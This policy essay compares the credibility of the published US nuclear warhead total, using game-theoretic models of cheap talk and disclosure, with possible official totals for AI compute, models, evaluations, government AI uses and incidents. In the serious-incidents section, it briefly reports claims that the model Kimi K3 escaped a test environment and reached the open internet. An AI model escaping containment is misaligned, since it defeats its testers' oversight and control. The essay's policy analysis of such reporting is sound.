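No foreign government can count the warheads in American depots to check the official total. The published totals closely match estimates by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), but this is only partial evidence that they are true, because FAS relies partly on official statements. Russia and China have to judge a figure like 3,748 mainly by what Washington would gain or risk by publishing a false one.

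Economists worked out much of the theory for this kind of judgement in the early 1980s, with salesmen and customers in place of governments.

### When talk is cheap

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard model. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message about it. The receiver knows what the sender wants, allows for it when interpreting the message, and then takes an action that affects them both.

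In this model, the sender never reveals exactly what it knows unless sender and receiver want the same thing. It divides the possible values into ranges and in effect reports only which range contains the true value. Suppose a rival thinks a stockpile could hold anything from 3,000 to 5,000 warheads, all equally likely, and that the owner always wants the rival's estimate to be 200 below the truth. The rival would not believe an exact figure, because the owner would understate it and the rival would expect that.

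If a rival knows only that the total is between 3,000 and 5,000, and the owner wants the rival's guess to be 200 warheads too low, the owner can credibly convey at most whether the total is above or below 4,400. A rival who hears "below" will guess 3,700, the middle of the lower range, and one who hears "above" will guess 4,700. An owner with exactly 4,400 warheads would prefer a guess of 4,200, which is equally far from both. Owners with fewer warheads do better by saying "below" and owners with more do better by saying "above", so no owner gains by lying. If the owner wanted the guess to be only 40 too low, it could credibly distinguish five ranges. If it wanted the guess to be 500 or more too low, the rival could learn nothing from its message.

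Crawford and Sobel concluded that messages carry more information when the two sides' preferences are more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected mistakes in the proof of Crawford and Sobel's main theorem, but the theorem still holds. Research on diplomacy also draws on Crawford and Sobel's model, as Trager (2024) notes in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*.

If the American total were pure cheap talk, Moscow would have learned nothing from the last two digits of 5,113. It is also hard to say whether Washington would want to overstate or understate the number. States that want disarmament would welcome a small total, while a large one might impress rivals and reassure allies. All of them read the same fact sheet, so a false number that helped with one audience could hurt with another. The government therefore has less reason to misstate a public total than to shade a private message, though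 it could still lie.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a rival thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a government's declared total is true and a 10 percent chance that the government is hiding another 1,000 warheads. Out of a thousand governments in the same position, 900 would be honest and 100 would be hiding warheads.

Suppose first that a hider would always declare the same total as an honest government. All thousand governments then declare that total, 900 of them truthfully, so the rival's belief stays at 90 percent.

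Now suppose that fear of exposure stops half the hiders from declaring anything. That leaves declarations from 50 hiders and 900 honest governments, so the chance that a declaration is true rises to 900 out of 950, or about 94.7 percent. Finally, suppose that some years pass, during which a false total has a 50 percent chance of being exposed. About 25 hiders remain undetected, so the chance that an unexposed declaration is true rises to 900 out of 925, or about 97.3 percent.

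| Situation | Honest | Hiders | Chance the total is true | Chance for a rival who starts at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hiders declare | 900 | 100 | 90 percent | 50 percent |
| Half of hiders declare | 900 | 50 | 94.7 percent | 66.7 percent |
| Half of those would have been exposed, and none has been | 900 | 25 | 97.3 percent | 80 percent |

The last column shows how much the result depends on the rival's initial trust. Given the same evidence, a fairly trusting rival becomes almost certain that the number is true, while a suspicious one still sees a one-in-five chance that it is false. The first rival's expected number of hidden warheads falls from 100 to about 53 and then to about 27.

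Declaring the number adds nothing in the first row, and everything after that comes from the risk of exposure. The declaration accounts for only part of the last step, because foreign spies would look for hidden warheads whether or not Washington published a total. But it does give them an official figure to contradict. Before 2010, Washington had published no official count of its current stockpile, so evidence of 1,000 extra warheads would not have disproved one.

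### What could expose a false total

Nobody has published a measurement of how likely it is that a false American total would be discovered, and the "half" in the example is a placeholder. The obvious checks on the total are foreign intelligence, the budget, Congress and leaks.

Governments can use satellites to count missile silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads inside a bunker. Satellite monitoring may also get harder, because the US and Russia's promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring, for example by deliberate concealment, lapsed with New START in February 2026. Hartwell and Spilman point out that the 1972 treaty on missile defences introduced this promise and that New START kept it.

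The budget is a better check on warheads in working order. A thousand extra active warheads would need fresh tritium, inspections, spare parts and guarded storage, and Congress would have to pay for them all. The committees that fund the arsenal can obtain the classified figures. The law forbids members to reveal them, but a senator who knew a published total was false could object without giving the right number.

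Later administrations would also have to go along with a false total. Since 2010 the White House has changed parties three times, and each new administration inherits its predecessor's warhead records. The first Trump administration would have had a political motive to expose a false Obama total, but it published the next figure in the same series. This is probably the strongest reason to think the American totals are true, although both parties could keep up a deception they thought necessary for security.

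A government that wanted a hidden reserve could most easily cheat by labeling warheads as retired, which takes them out of the stockpile total, while keeping them fit to return. It would not need a secret depot, because the warheads' existence would be public knowledge and only their condition would be secret. Foreign intelligence would find that condition hard to judge from outside, and the published total would not help.

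These checks depend on American institutions. China has no opposition party or independent legislature to challenge a published total, so other governments would have to rely much more on their own intelligence to test it. Even if China published its figure in the same format as the American fact sheet, other governments would trust it less.

### What publication costs, and whether it binds

A costly signal is persuasive because a government with something to hide would lose too much by sending it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a public threat or commitment, so that people at home will punish them if they don't follow through. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their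 hands, even though the ability to do so makes war more likely. Fearon acknowledged that real cases do not always fit the model, and that it does not explain why its logic against bluffing sometimes fails.

Publishing a stockpile total costs almost nothing, since the warheads cost the same whether or not the public knows how many there are. Dismantling them takes money and effort, and a government that secretly planned to rebuild its force would be reluctant to do it. But dismantlement can persuade other governments only if they can see that it happened, and they know about American dismantlement mainly through another uninspected number.

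Publishing the total also does little to tie the government's hands. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tying one's hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked on it in the 1950s, when the United States needed to make its threats to defend distant interests believable. A stockpile total contains no threat or promise. It gives the size of the stockpile on one past date, and the September 2023 total was more than nine months old when it was released in July 2024. The president could have ordered an increase the day after its release without making the figure false.

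Clinton came closest to a promise in 2010, when she said that the United States would make the number public "beginning today". The later refusals to publish were a test of whether breaking that promise would do serious political damage. FAS and other arms-control groups protested, and two administrations eventually resumed publication, but nothing in the public record suggests that voters, Congress or allies punished anyone for the gaps.

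Publishing the total regularly does impose a weaker constraint. If a president added several hundred warheads, the increase would appear in the next total and he would have to explain it. He could avoid that by ending publication, as Macron did in France, but other governments would notice.

### What silence means

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller of apples in closed boxes. Customers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and the seller knows the exact number. He can keep quiet about it but cannot lie, because customers can count the apples afterwards and hold him to what he said.

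If a seller says that a box holds at least six apples, customers conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller can foresee this, so he discloses the true number even when it is low.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, found the same for a salesman who knows several facts about his product. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable, so his best response is to disclose everything. The result holds only if he cannot misreport a fact, disclosure costs him nothing, and buyers can tell when he is withholding something.

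Only the last condition clearly applies to the American stockpile, since everyone can see when a total is missing. Officials could publish a false number, and the Pentagon has sometimes thought that publishing a true one would do harm. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into models where nobody can lie and models of cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty. The American total falls between the two, because officials can lie about it but run some risk if they do.

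Governments also disagree about what counts as bad news, whereas every customer wants more apples. A large stockpile would disappoint a state that wants disarmament, while a small one would please a state considering an attack. Silence might therefore hide strength or weakness, and Hartwell and Spilman note that ambiguity can help a state in an inferior position. China had a small arsenal for much of its history and would have had that reason for secrecy.

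In the invented example, half of the hiders, 50 governments, still declare nothing. What a rival can infer from their silence depends on how often honest governments are silent too.

| Honest governments that stay silent | Chance that a silent government is hiding warheads | Chance that a declared total is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 percent | 94.7 percent |
| One in ten | 35.7 percent | 94.2 percent |
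| Half | 10 percent | 90 percent |

If honest governments are silent as often as governments with something to hide, a rival learns nothing from either silence or a declaration. The US government at first refused to release or withheld at least six of its fourteen totals for 2010 to 2023, which puts it nearer the bottom row than the top. Interrupting publication for bureaucratic or diplomatic reasons makes a later gap less alarming to other governments, but it also makes a published number less reassuring.

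The totals that came out later show that silence did not conceal a fast build-up. None of the three totals withheld under Trump was higher than the last one already public. Of the three that the Biden administration refused to release, the highest exceeded the last public figure by 18 warheads. The four totals that the Obama administration published late had fallen every year. A foreign analyst who feared a larger arsenal and reasoned like Grossman's customers would have wrongly concluded in 2019 or 2023 that the stockpile was growing fast.

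That is good evidence against a build-up that officials meant to admit later. It is weaker evidence against one they meant to keep secret, because the same government supplied the totals and nobody inspected them. A government that hid warheads during a gap could also leave them out of later figures.

An analyst who was suspicious of the missing figures would have done better on dismantlement, because the figures withheld under Trump would have shown a slowdown. However, there is no evidence that officials withheld them for that reason.

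American practice also fits one of Milgrom's variations, in which buyers can take in only a limited number of facts and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Blinken had one speech at the 2022 Review Conference, and in it he cited the percentage by which the stockpile had shrunk since 1967.

The present gap may differ from the earlier ones, which fell almost entirely within the life of New START. The United States had less reason to enlarge its stockpile while the treaty limited how many strategic warheads it could deploy, but that limit has ended. Even a new total would not show the quickest response to this change, which is to move stored warheads onto missiles, because doing so leaves the stockpile the same size.

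### Why honest governments keep secrets

Secrecy has sometimes misled other governments. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. In 2002, American intelligence concluded, almost entirely from presumption, that the programmes were continuing. Iraq's known skill at concealment seemed to explain the lack of direct evidence. The United States invaded the next year.

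Some military secrets are worth keeping even if they make other governments suspicious. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, examined capabilities that may stop working once an adversary knows about them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told Moscow, American forces needed years to recover even part of the capability.

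Green and Long advise governments to conceal a capability that is unique and cheap to counter, and think they can more easily reveal one that is neither. In 1983, for example, Washington disclosed intercepts of Soviet air-defence radio to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The interception method was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications. Their later article, *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020), argues that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary can find a countermeasure.

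A stockpile total is among the safer figures to publish, because a rival cannot use it to disable a single warhead. Secretly holding another 1,000 warheads would also make little sense for a country that relies on deterrence, since a rival cannot fear warheads it doesn't know about. Hiding them would help mainly in a war, or in avoiding criticism at home and abroad. It would not help the United States evade an arms-control limit, because no treaty has ever capped its whole stockpile.

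But Green and Long also report that in the 1980s Washington apparently fed Soviet intelligence misleading information about stealth aircraft, so that Moscow would know the aircraft worked without learning how to counter them. A Russian analyst who remembers that might reasonably start with less than 90 percent confidence in an American fact sheet.

Inspections would answer much of this doubt, but they bring their own danger. In the model that Coe and Vaynman built, one state can try to arm in secret, and another offers it a better settlement in return for restraint. Secret cheating does not pay if

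δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is what a cheater can expect to lose. S is the extra value that the deal creates. The cheater forfeits it if its attempt to arm succeeds and becomes obvious (probability λ), or if the other side detects the attempt before it succeeds (probability τ). The right side is what the cheater can expect to gain. G is how much better off the cheater is with the new weapons than if it is caught and punished, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ discounts future payoffs.

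Inspections increase openness, but they can also show the inspecting state how to attack a base more effectively or reveal that other forces are weaker than they look. If inspectors learn too much, their government may gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. A deal with inspections is therefore possible only if the openness needed to deter cheating is no greater than what the inspected state can safely allow. For some weapons, no level of openness meets both requirements.

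Coe and Vaynman find that this problem existed well before nuclear weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because it feared they would expose weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which governments could count through ordinary espionage. During the Cold War, too, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

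Warheads are a hard case by these standards because they are small, and inspectors would have to look for them at military bases and weapons plants that contain many other secrets. Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reports as a form of openness and warn that readers may infer more from them than the government meant to disclose. American intelligence officials had the same worry about plutonium in 2010. A single total is safe to publish because it reveals very little else, but for the same reason it barely helps anyone catch a lie.

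Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that small satellites and AI could improve monitoring but still make agreements harder to reach, because the information they collect can also give the monitoring side a military advantage.

How much checking a number needs also depends on the size of the arsenal. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating would change the balance of power less. An undeclared 1,000 American warheads would add about a quarter to the stockpile and do little to change what a rival already faces. If China declared 600 warheads and hid another 1,000, its real arsenal would be more than two and a half times the declared one.

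### How New START declarations compare

New START produced official warhead numbers under very different rules.

| | US stockpile total | New START declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All active and inactive warheads | Deployed strategic warheads and launchers |
| Verification | Whatever outsiders can find for themselves | Inspections, notifications and each side's own intelligence |
| Reciprocity | None | Both sides exchanged data twice a year |
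| Duration | A new decision for every year | Ten years, later extended to fifteen |
| Ease of withdrawal | Either department can refuse, without notice | Three months' notice and a statement of reasons |

The treaty also set up a forum for questions, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was supposed to meet at least twice a year in Geneva. Hartwell and Spilman describe how both governments used it to raise doubts about each other's compliance. The stockpile total comes with no such forum, so outsiders could only guess why it rose in fiscal year 2019.

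In *International Institutions*, Martin (2010) distinguishes two ways an institution can influence states, by creating commitments and by serving as a costly signal. New START did some of both. It committed each side to a limit and to regular reports, and accepting its inspections was a costly signal, because a government that meant to cheat would have had good reason not to let inspectors open its missiles and count the warheads. The voluntary total creates little commitment and is only a weak signal of this kind.

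Treaties are slow, however, and cover only what both sides will accept. To conclude one, an American president needs the other government's signature and the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), many former supporters of binding arms control decided in the 1990s that voluntary transparency and cooperative projects could reduce shared nuclear dangers faster. The United States released the first stockpile total 25 days after signing New START, months before the treaty took effect the following February and its own declarations could begin.

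The treaty's guarantees also proved weaker than its text suggested. Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. The commission held its last session in October 2021, and Russia postponed the one planned for November 2022. In February 2023, without using the withdrawal clause, Russia suspended its part in what the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* calls the treaty's "transparency process".

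In the last three years of exchanges under New START, neither side could inspect the other's figures on the ground, although both were still legally required to exchange them. Each side had to judge the other's declarations largely as a rival would judge the American stockpile total, by its own intelligence and by what the other side risked if it lied. The stockpile total was voluntary and did not depend on Russian cooperation. Washington published three more totals in July 2024, more than a year after it had stopped publishing its treaty numbers.

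## Which AI figures could a government publish as a total?

Four things made the warhead total easy to publish once officials had agreed to do it. Warheads are discrete objects. The US government owns all the American ones and keeps a record of each. The Energy and Defense departments agree on which warheads count. And the total changes slowly, so a figure several months old is usually still close to correct.

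AI figures meet these conditions unevenly, and those that meet them best tend to cover the least important activity.

| Figure | Unit | Who holds the data | How fast it dates | What secrecy would leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned compute | Calculations per second | Government agencies | Slowly | Machines used by intelligence agencies and other classified systems |
| National compute | Calculations per second, or chips | Mostly companies | Within months | Classified systems outside company data centres |
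| Models above a threshold | A model | Developers | With each new model | Models built or adapted for secret work |
| Capability evaluation results | A score on a particular test | Government testers and developers | Within months | Dangerous tasks and classified tests |
| Government AI uses | A "use case" | Each agency | Within a year | Military and intelligence uses |
| Serious incidents | An incident | Companies and other operators | As reports arrive | Accidents in secret programmes |

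### Compute

Chips are as easy to count as warheads, but one chip may be many times as fast as another. Measuring calculations per second accounts for this difference. The TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, has published such measurements twice a year since 1993, using results that the machines' owners choose to submit. It ranks the machines by Linpack, a test that requires high numerical precision. AI work can use lower precision, which a second test, HPL-MxP, allows.

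The United States and China could each publish a true figure that puts its own supercomputer ahead, because the ranking can change with the test. In June 2026 the Chinese machine LineShine took first place on the Linpack test with 2.198 exaflops (quintillion calculations per second), according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). El Capitan, the American machine it displaced, scored 1.809. On the HPL-MxP test, however, El Capitan scored 16.7 exaflops and LineShine 7.92.

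The United States could publish a partial total for government-owned compute now, because TOP500 already lists the Energy Department's three biggest machines. El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora add up to 4.17 exaflops on Linpack and 39.7 exaflops on the test that better resembles AI work. The Linpack total was 4.11 exaflops a year earlier, on TOP500's June 2025 list, so it grew by less than 2 percent, about as slowly as the nuclear stockpile changes.

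El Capitan also shows that a government can publish a machine's speed while keeping its work secret. The US government uses it to develop and maintain its nuclear weapons (Reuters, *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, carried by Hong Kong's The Standard, 2026).

But these machines are a small part of American compute. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have built huge systems for AI, and most cloud companies do not submit theirs to the ranking. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that LineShine would not make the top five if cloud companies submitted their systems. A government can also rent capacity from these companies, so a total of the compute it owns would not show how much it can use.

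A national total would cover the systems that matter most, but the government would first have to get the data from companies. It would also need rules for cases that never arise with warheads, such as an American company owning a data centre abroad or renting one in the US to a foreign customer. The government would get a different total depending on whether it counted by location, owner or user.

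### What outsiders can estimate

Without an official national total, other governments have to rely on their own intelligence and on private researchers. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, has compiled a list of large AI supercomputers. The largest in March 2025 was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's xAI, with 200,000 AI chips, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026). *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim, used Epoch AI's data and found that Colossus was probably already more powerful than El Capitan, as The Standard reports.

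Pilz and his colleagues estimated that their data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, which would mean the total is five to ten times what they counted. The missing machines may also differ from the listed ones, because a list built from public information tends to miss machines whose owners don't disclose them.

The Federation of American Scientists has usually estimated the nuclear stockpile to within a few percent. Outsiders know less about national compute, so they would learn much more from an official compute figure than they did from the stockpile total, provided they believed it.

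A published compute total would soon be out of date, though. In the same study, the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled about every nine months. If national compute grew at that rate and the government took ten months to publish the total, as it did with the September 2023 stockpile, actual compute would be more than double the published figure by the time it came out.

### How China's machines left the TOP500

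The TOP500 supercomputer ranking gives some idea of why a country might stop volunteering computing figures. Chinese machines led the ranking for much of the 2010s, but then the country's newest and fastest machines stopped appearing in it.

Sources disagree about when this happened. insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) dates it to 2017, and Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs* (2026) gives 2019 as the year of the last submission. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* dates it to around 2021, and Reuters dates it to 2023.

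Some of these dates probably describe different stages. Before LineShine, a Chinese machine last led the ranking in 2017. Tom's Hardware describes the fastest systems, whereas Reuters called LineShine China's first listing in three years. Older Chinese machines stayed on the list until faster systems pushed them out. Their number fell from 63 to 46 between the November 2024 and June 2025 editions, according to TOP500, and China added no new ones.

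The reports are right that China held back its leading machines, although it withdrew more gradually than "stopped" suggests. The evidence about its motive is weaker. In 2022 an unnamed Chinese scientist said that submissions had "halted indefinitely" and blamed trade friction with the United States, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. By then the United States had put at least 12 Chinese organisations connected with supercomputing on an export blacklist. According to Tom's Hardware, Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, has said that Chinese researchers told him they were not allowed to submit. The ministry that supervises the research did not respond to the South China Morning Post's request for comment.

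The explanation is plausible because a high ranking could lead to more sanctions. Publishing the American stockpile total posed no comparable risk, since no foreign government could cut off the supply of warheads.

Outsiders still learned of two of the missing systems, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, from scientific papers competing for a supercomputing prize. Meanwhile, the Chinese Society of Computer Science kept publishing its own list of the country's top 100 machines. The fastest on the 2024 list reached 487.94 petaflops, just under half an exaflop, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers*. The society had left out every machine that exceeds an exaflop, so anyone who took the list as complete would have badly underestimated Chinese capacity.

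China's return in 2026 was selective. LineShine uses Chinese-designed processors, so Washington has less to cut off. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes the machine in detail but notes that the exact processor model, its manufacturer and the manufacturing process are not stated. Those facts would help most in designing new export controls. TOP500 (2026) reported no other big Chinese system in its November list.

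A machine can be missing from the TOP500 for reasons other than government secrecy. The Next Platform (2025) points out that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois also declines to submit results. Individual computing centres supplied the entries, so the list was never a Chinese government total, and China could withdraw its best machines one at a time while dozens of older ones stayed on it.

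### Models above a threshold

A government could count the AI models that took more than a stated amount of compute to train. The total would depend on the threshold, and lawmakers have chosen different ones. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26, ten times higher. The EU law requires the European Commission to publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, so an official count could come from that list.

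Developers hold the training records, and only they know about all their unreleased models. They can also lower the count by stopping training just below the threshold. A count based on California's threshold would leave out a model trained with 9 × 10^25 calculations, even if better methods made it more capable than one above the threshold.

It is also unclear what counts as one model, since a developer may release several versions under one name or adapt one model for ten customers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that only the newer of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks. A count by name would treat these versions as one model, but a count by version would rise constantly.

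A count of AI models by capability is closer to what governments care about than a count by compute, but the total then depends on the score a model needs to be counted. In July 2026, UK AISI and its counterpart in the US Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test was UK AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a corporate network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and that four publicly released closed models had already completed it.

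The accurate total depends on how often a model has to succeed to be counted. It is five models if a single success is enough, and apparently two if a model has to succeed more often than it fails, since the best results were six and seven successes out of ten.

### Government test results

Governments at least control the results of their own tests. For its first two years, UK AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It then published a public summary, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives reasons for publishing that include transparency, public trust and a better-informed debate. These resemble the American reasons for releasing the stockpile total.

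The summary pools results from more than 30 systems. It charts the best performance so far and does not compare developers. By 2025, for example, models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. The institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Like an aggregate figure, the report conveys the general level of capability without the most sensitive details.

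These results go out of date much faster than a warhead count. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and it found that two later models had substantially exceeded both trends.

The test was also nearly too easy for the best models. It contained only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. The institute limited how much text a model could process on each task, to make results comparable over time. Without that limit, models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a figure.

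CAISI publishes results for named models, and its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the results depend on the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) included some tests that are not public and found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did worst. UK AISI looked only at cyber skills and estimated that leading open models, including this one, were four to seven months behind closed models.

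CAISI and AISI may both be right, because they measured different things. But a government that wanted a single number for its lead could choose from a range of two to eight months. To interpret the figure, a reader would need to know the model, the tests and the date.

CAISI has published far fewer evaluations than it has carried out. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and that its agreements with companies allowed testing in classified environments. Its published evaluations include four of Chinese models, two from DeepSeek and two from Moonshot. The text of the joint report on Kimi K3 compares the Chinese model with the average for the most capable American models without giving their individual scores.

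Publication may also be as easy to interrupt as it was with the stockpile. On 13 August 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary about press reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments. Khanna (2026) also cited a report that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He was asking for an explanation, so his letter does not prove that the reports were true. CAISI had published its cyber results for Kimi K3 three weeks earlier, so publication had not stopped completely by then.

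### Government uses of AI

The United States already publishes one AI total every year. An executive order and a statute require federal agencies to publish lists of their AI uses, as the government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* explains. The release of the stockpile total is not legally required. The latest count is 3,611 uses in 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 2025 uses.

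The main weakness of the total is its unit, the "use case". A small pilot and a system that a whole department depends on can each count as one. Agencies also report ordinary commercial software in bulk, under the *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which collects the lists for the White House. OMB's rules exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so the total leaves out the uses that would most interest a foreign military.

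Even the growth rate is uncertain. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts the increase at 69 percent, whereas the official figures give 105 percent. Both give roughly 3,600 uses in 2025, so their 2024 totals must differ. The Brookings percentage implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. The most likely reason for the difference is that agencies added entries after the first version of the 2024 list, which was current as of 16 December.

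NASA accounted for more than a fifth of the official government-wide increase. It reported 425 uses, a rise of about 2,260 percent, according to FedScoop, which implies about 18 the year before. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, said the overall growth probably reflected both new uses and better reporting, as well as NASA's increase.

A total for a narrower category might be more useful, such as one for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, looked at 11 agencies. Their reported uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282 in a year, while their reported uses of all AI only doubled. But a total like this still depends on each agency classifying its own systems correctly.

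### Serious incidents

California's law comes closest to requiring a published incident summary. It requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Starting in 2027, the office must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information, leaving out anything that would endanger national security or reveal trade secrets. The EU's AI Act also requires companies to report serious incidents, but to the authorities, not the public.

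A count like this depends on companies noticing incidents and admitting to them. It also needs a rule for whether to include incidents that caused no harm. Khanna cites reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August 2026 and reached the open internet. California's definition turns mainly on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so an escape that hurt nobody might not count. A national total would also need a rule for whether to include a Chinese model that escaped while outsiders were testing it.

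A rising count would be hard to interpret for the same reason as NASA's jump. It could mean that AI systems were causing more harm or that companies had become more honest. A low count would be no easier to interpret, because a government that did not look for incidents would report very few.

### A hypothetical fact sheet

The 2010 nuclear fact sheet gave yearly totals and withheld warhead types and locations. The table below is a hypothetical American equivalent for AI, which no government has proposed. It is dated 30 September, like the stockpile count.

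| Hypothetical entry | Counting rule | Nearest public figure | Where the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government compute | Combined HPL-MxP speed of federally owned machines | 39.7 exaflops for three Energy Department machines | Misses rented and classified capacity |
| National compute | The same measure for all AI data centres on US soil | No known official total | Misses American-owned centres abroad and relies on company data |
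| Large models | Models developed in the US with more than 10^26 training calculations | No known official total | Gives no clear way to count new versions |
| Government AI uses | Uses listed by agencies outside defence and intelligence | 3,611 in 2025 | Counts a minor tool and a major system equally |
| Serious incidents | Incidents reported during the fiscal year | No known official total | Rises when reporting improves |

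The first entry could mislead even if every number were correct. If the government owns 20 exaflops of capacity, shuts down a 5-exaflop machine and rents 50 exaflops from a cloud company, the published total falls from 20 to 15 while the capacity available to the government rises to 65. A government could therefore hide an expansion by renting more. Including rented capacity in the entry would prevent this, but an agency's contracts may be secret.

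The second entry is better suited to some secret work. A company's data centre adds the same capacity to the total whether its customer is a film studio or an intelligence agency, so the government could include that capacity without revealing who uses it. Similarly, the stockpile total includes the warheads in Europe without naming the countries that host them.

The nuclear fact sheet's historical series would be harder to copy. A warhead counted as one in both 1962 and 2009, but a compute series needs the same benchmark throughout, and many older machines never ran HPL-MxP. Officials would have to estimate the older machines' results or start the series later. They would also have to decide when a machine leaves the total, since its owner can switch it off, keep it in reserve or move it to work unrelated to AI.

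Government compute and government AI uses are the only two of the five entries that the United States could fill in now without collecting new data from companies. A national compute figure would help other governments more, and a rounded figure published within a few months would be more useful than an exact one published a year late. Test results do not fit on the sheet because scores from different tests cannot be added together. A government that wants to publish them would do better to give the model, the tests and the date each time, as CAISI did in its evaluation of DeepSeek.

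## Would publishing AI figures make states safer?

No government is known to have published a total for its country's compute, so nobody has seen how a rival would react to one. The evidence comes instead from earlier technology races, game theory and a laboratory experiment. It is mixed, because an official figure might show a worried rival that it has less to fear, or that it is close enough to win by cutting corners.

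### The case for publishing

Governments have raced against rivals they badly overestimated. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of the race to build intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping that the United States would feel too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961 it discovered that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles, when the United States had 40, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

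Emery-Xu and his co-authors think a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented that race. But Khrushchev's boast was also a voluntary public statement about Soviet capability, and it made American fears worse. An honest figure of 4 would have calmed Washington, but it would also have exposed Soviet weakness, so Moscow had good reason to hide it.

An official compute figure could correct a large error in estimates of a country's compute, as the White House's 2007 announcement did for public estimates of the US warhead total. This is an inference from the nuclear case, and no study has shown that a government changes its AI plans when it learns a rival's true compute.

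Publication could also help legislatures and the public. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks in public. Members of Congress can obtain the warhead total even when it is classified. Companies hold most of the data on compute, so there may be no equivalent AI figure for legislators to request. A published figure might not make legislators more cautious, though, because voters who learn their country is behind may demand that it speed up.

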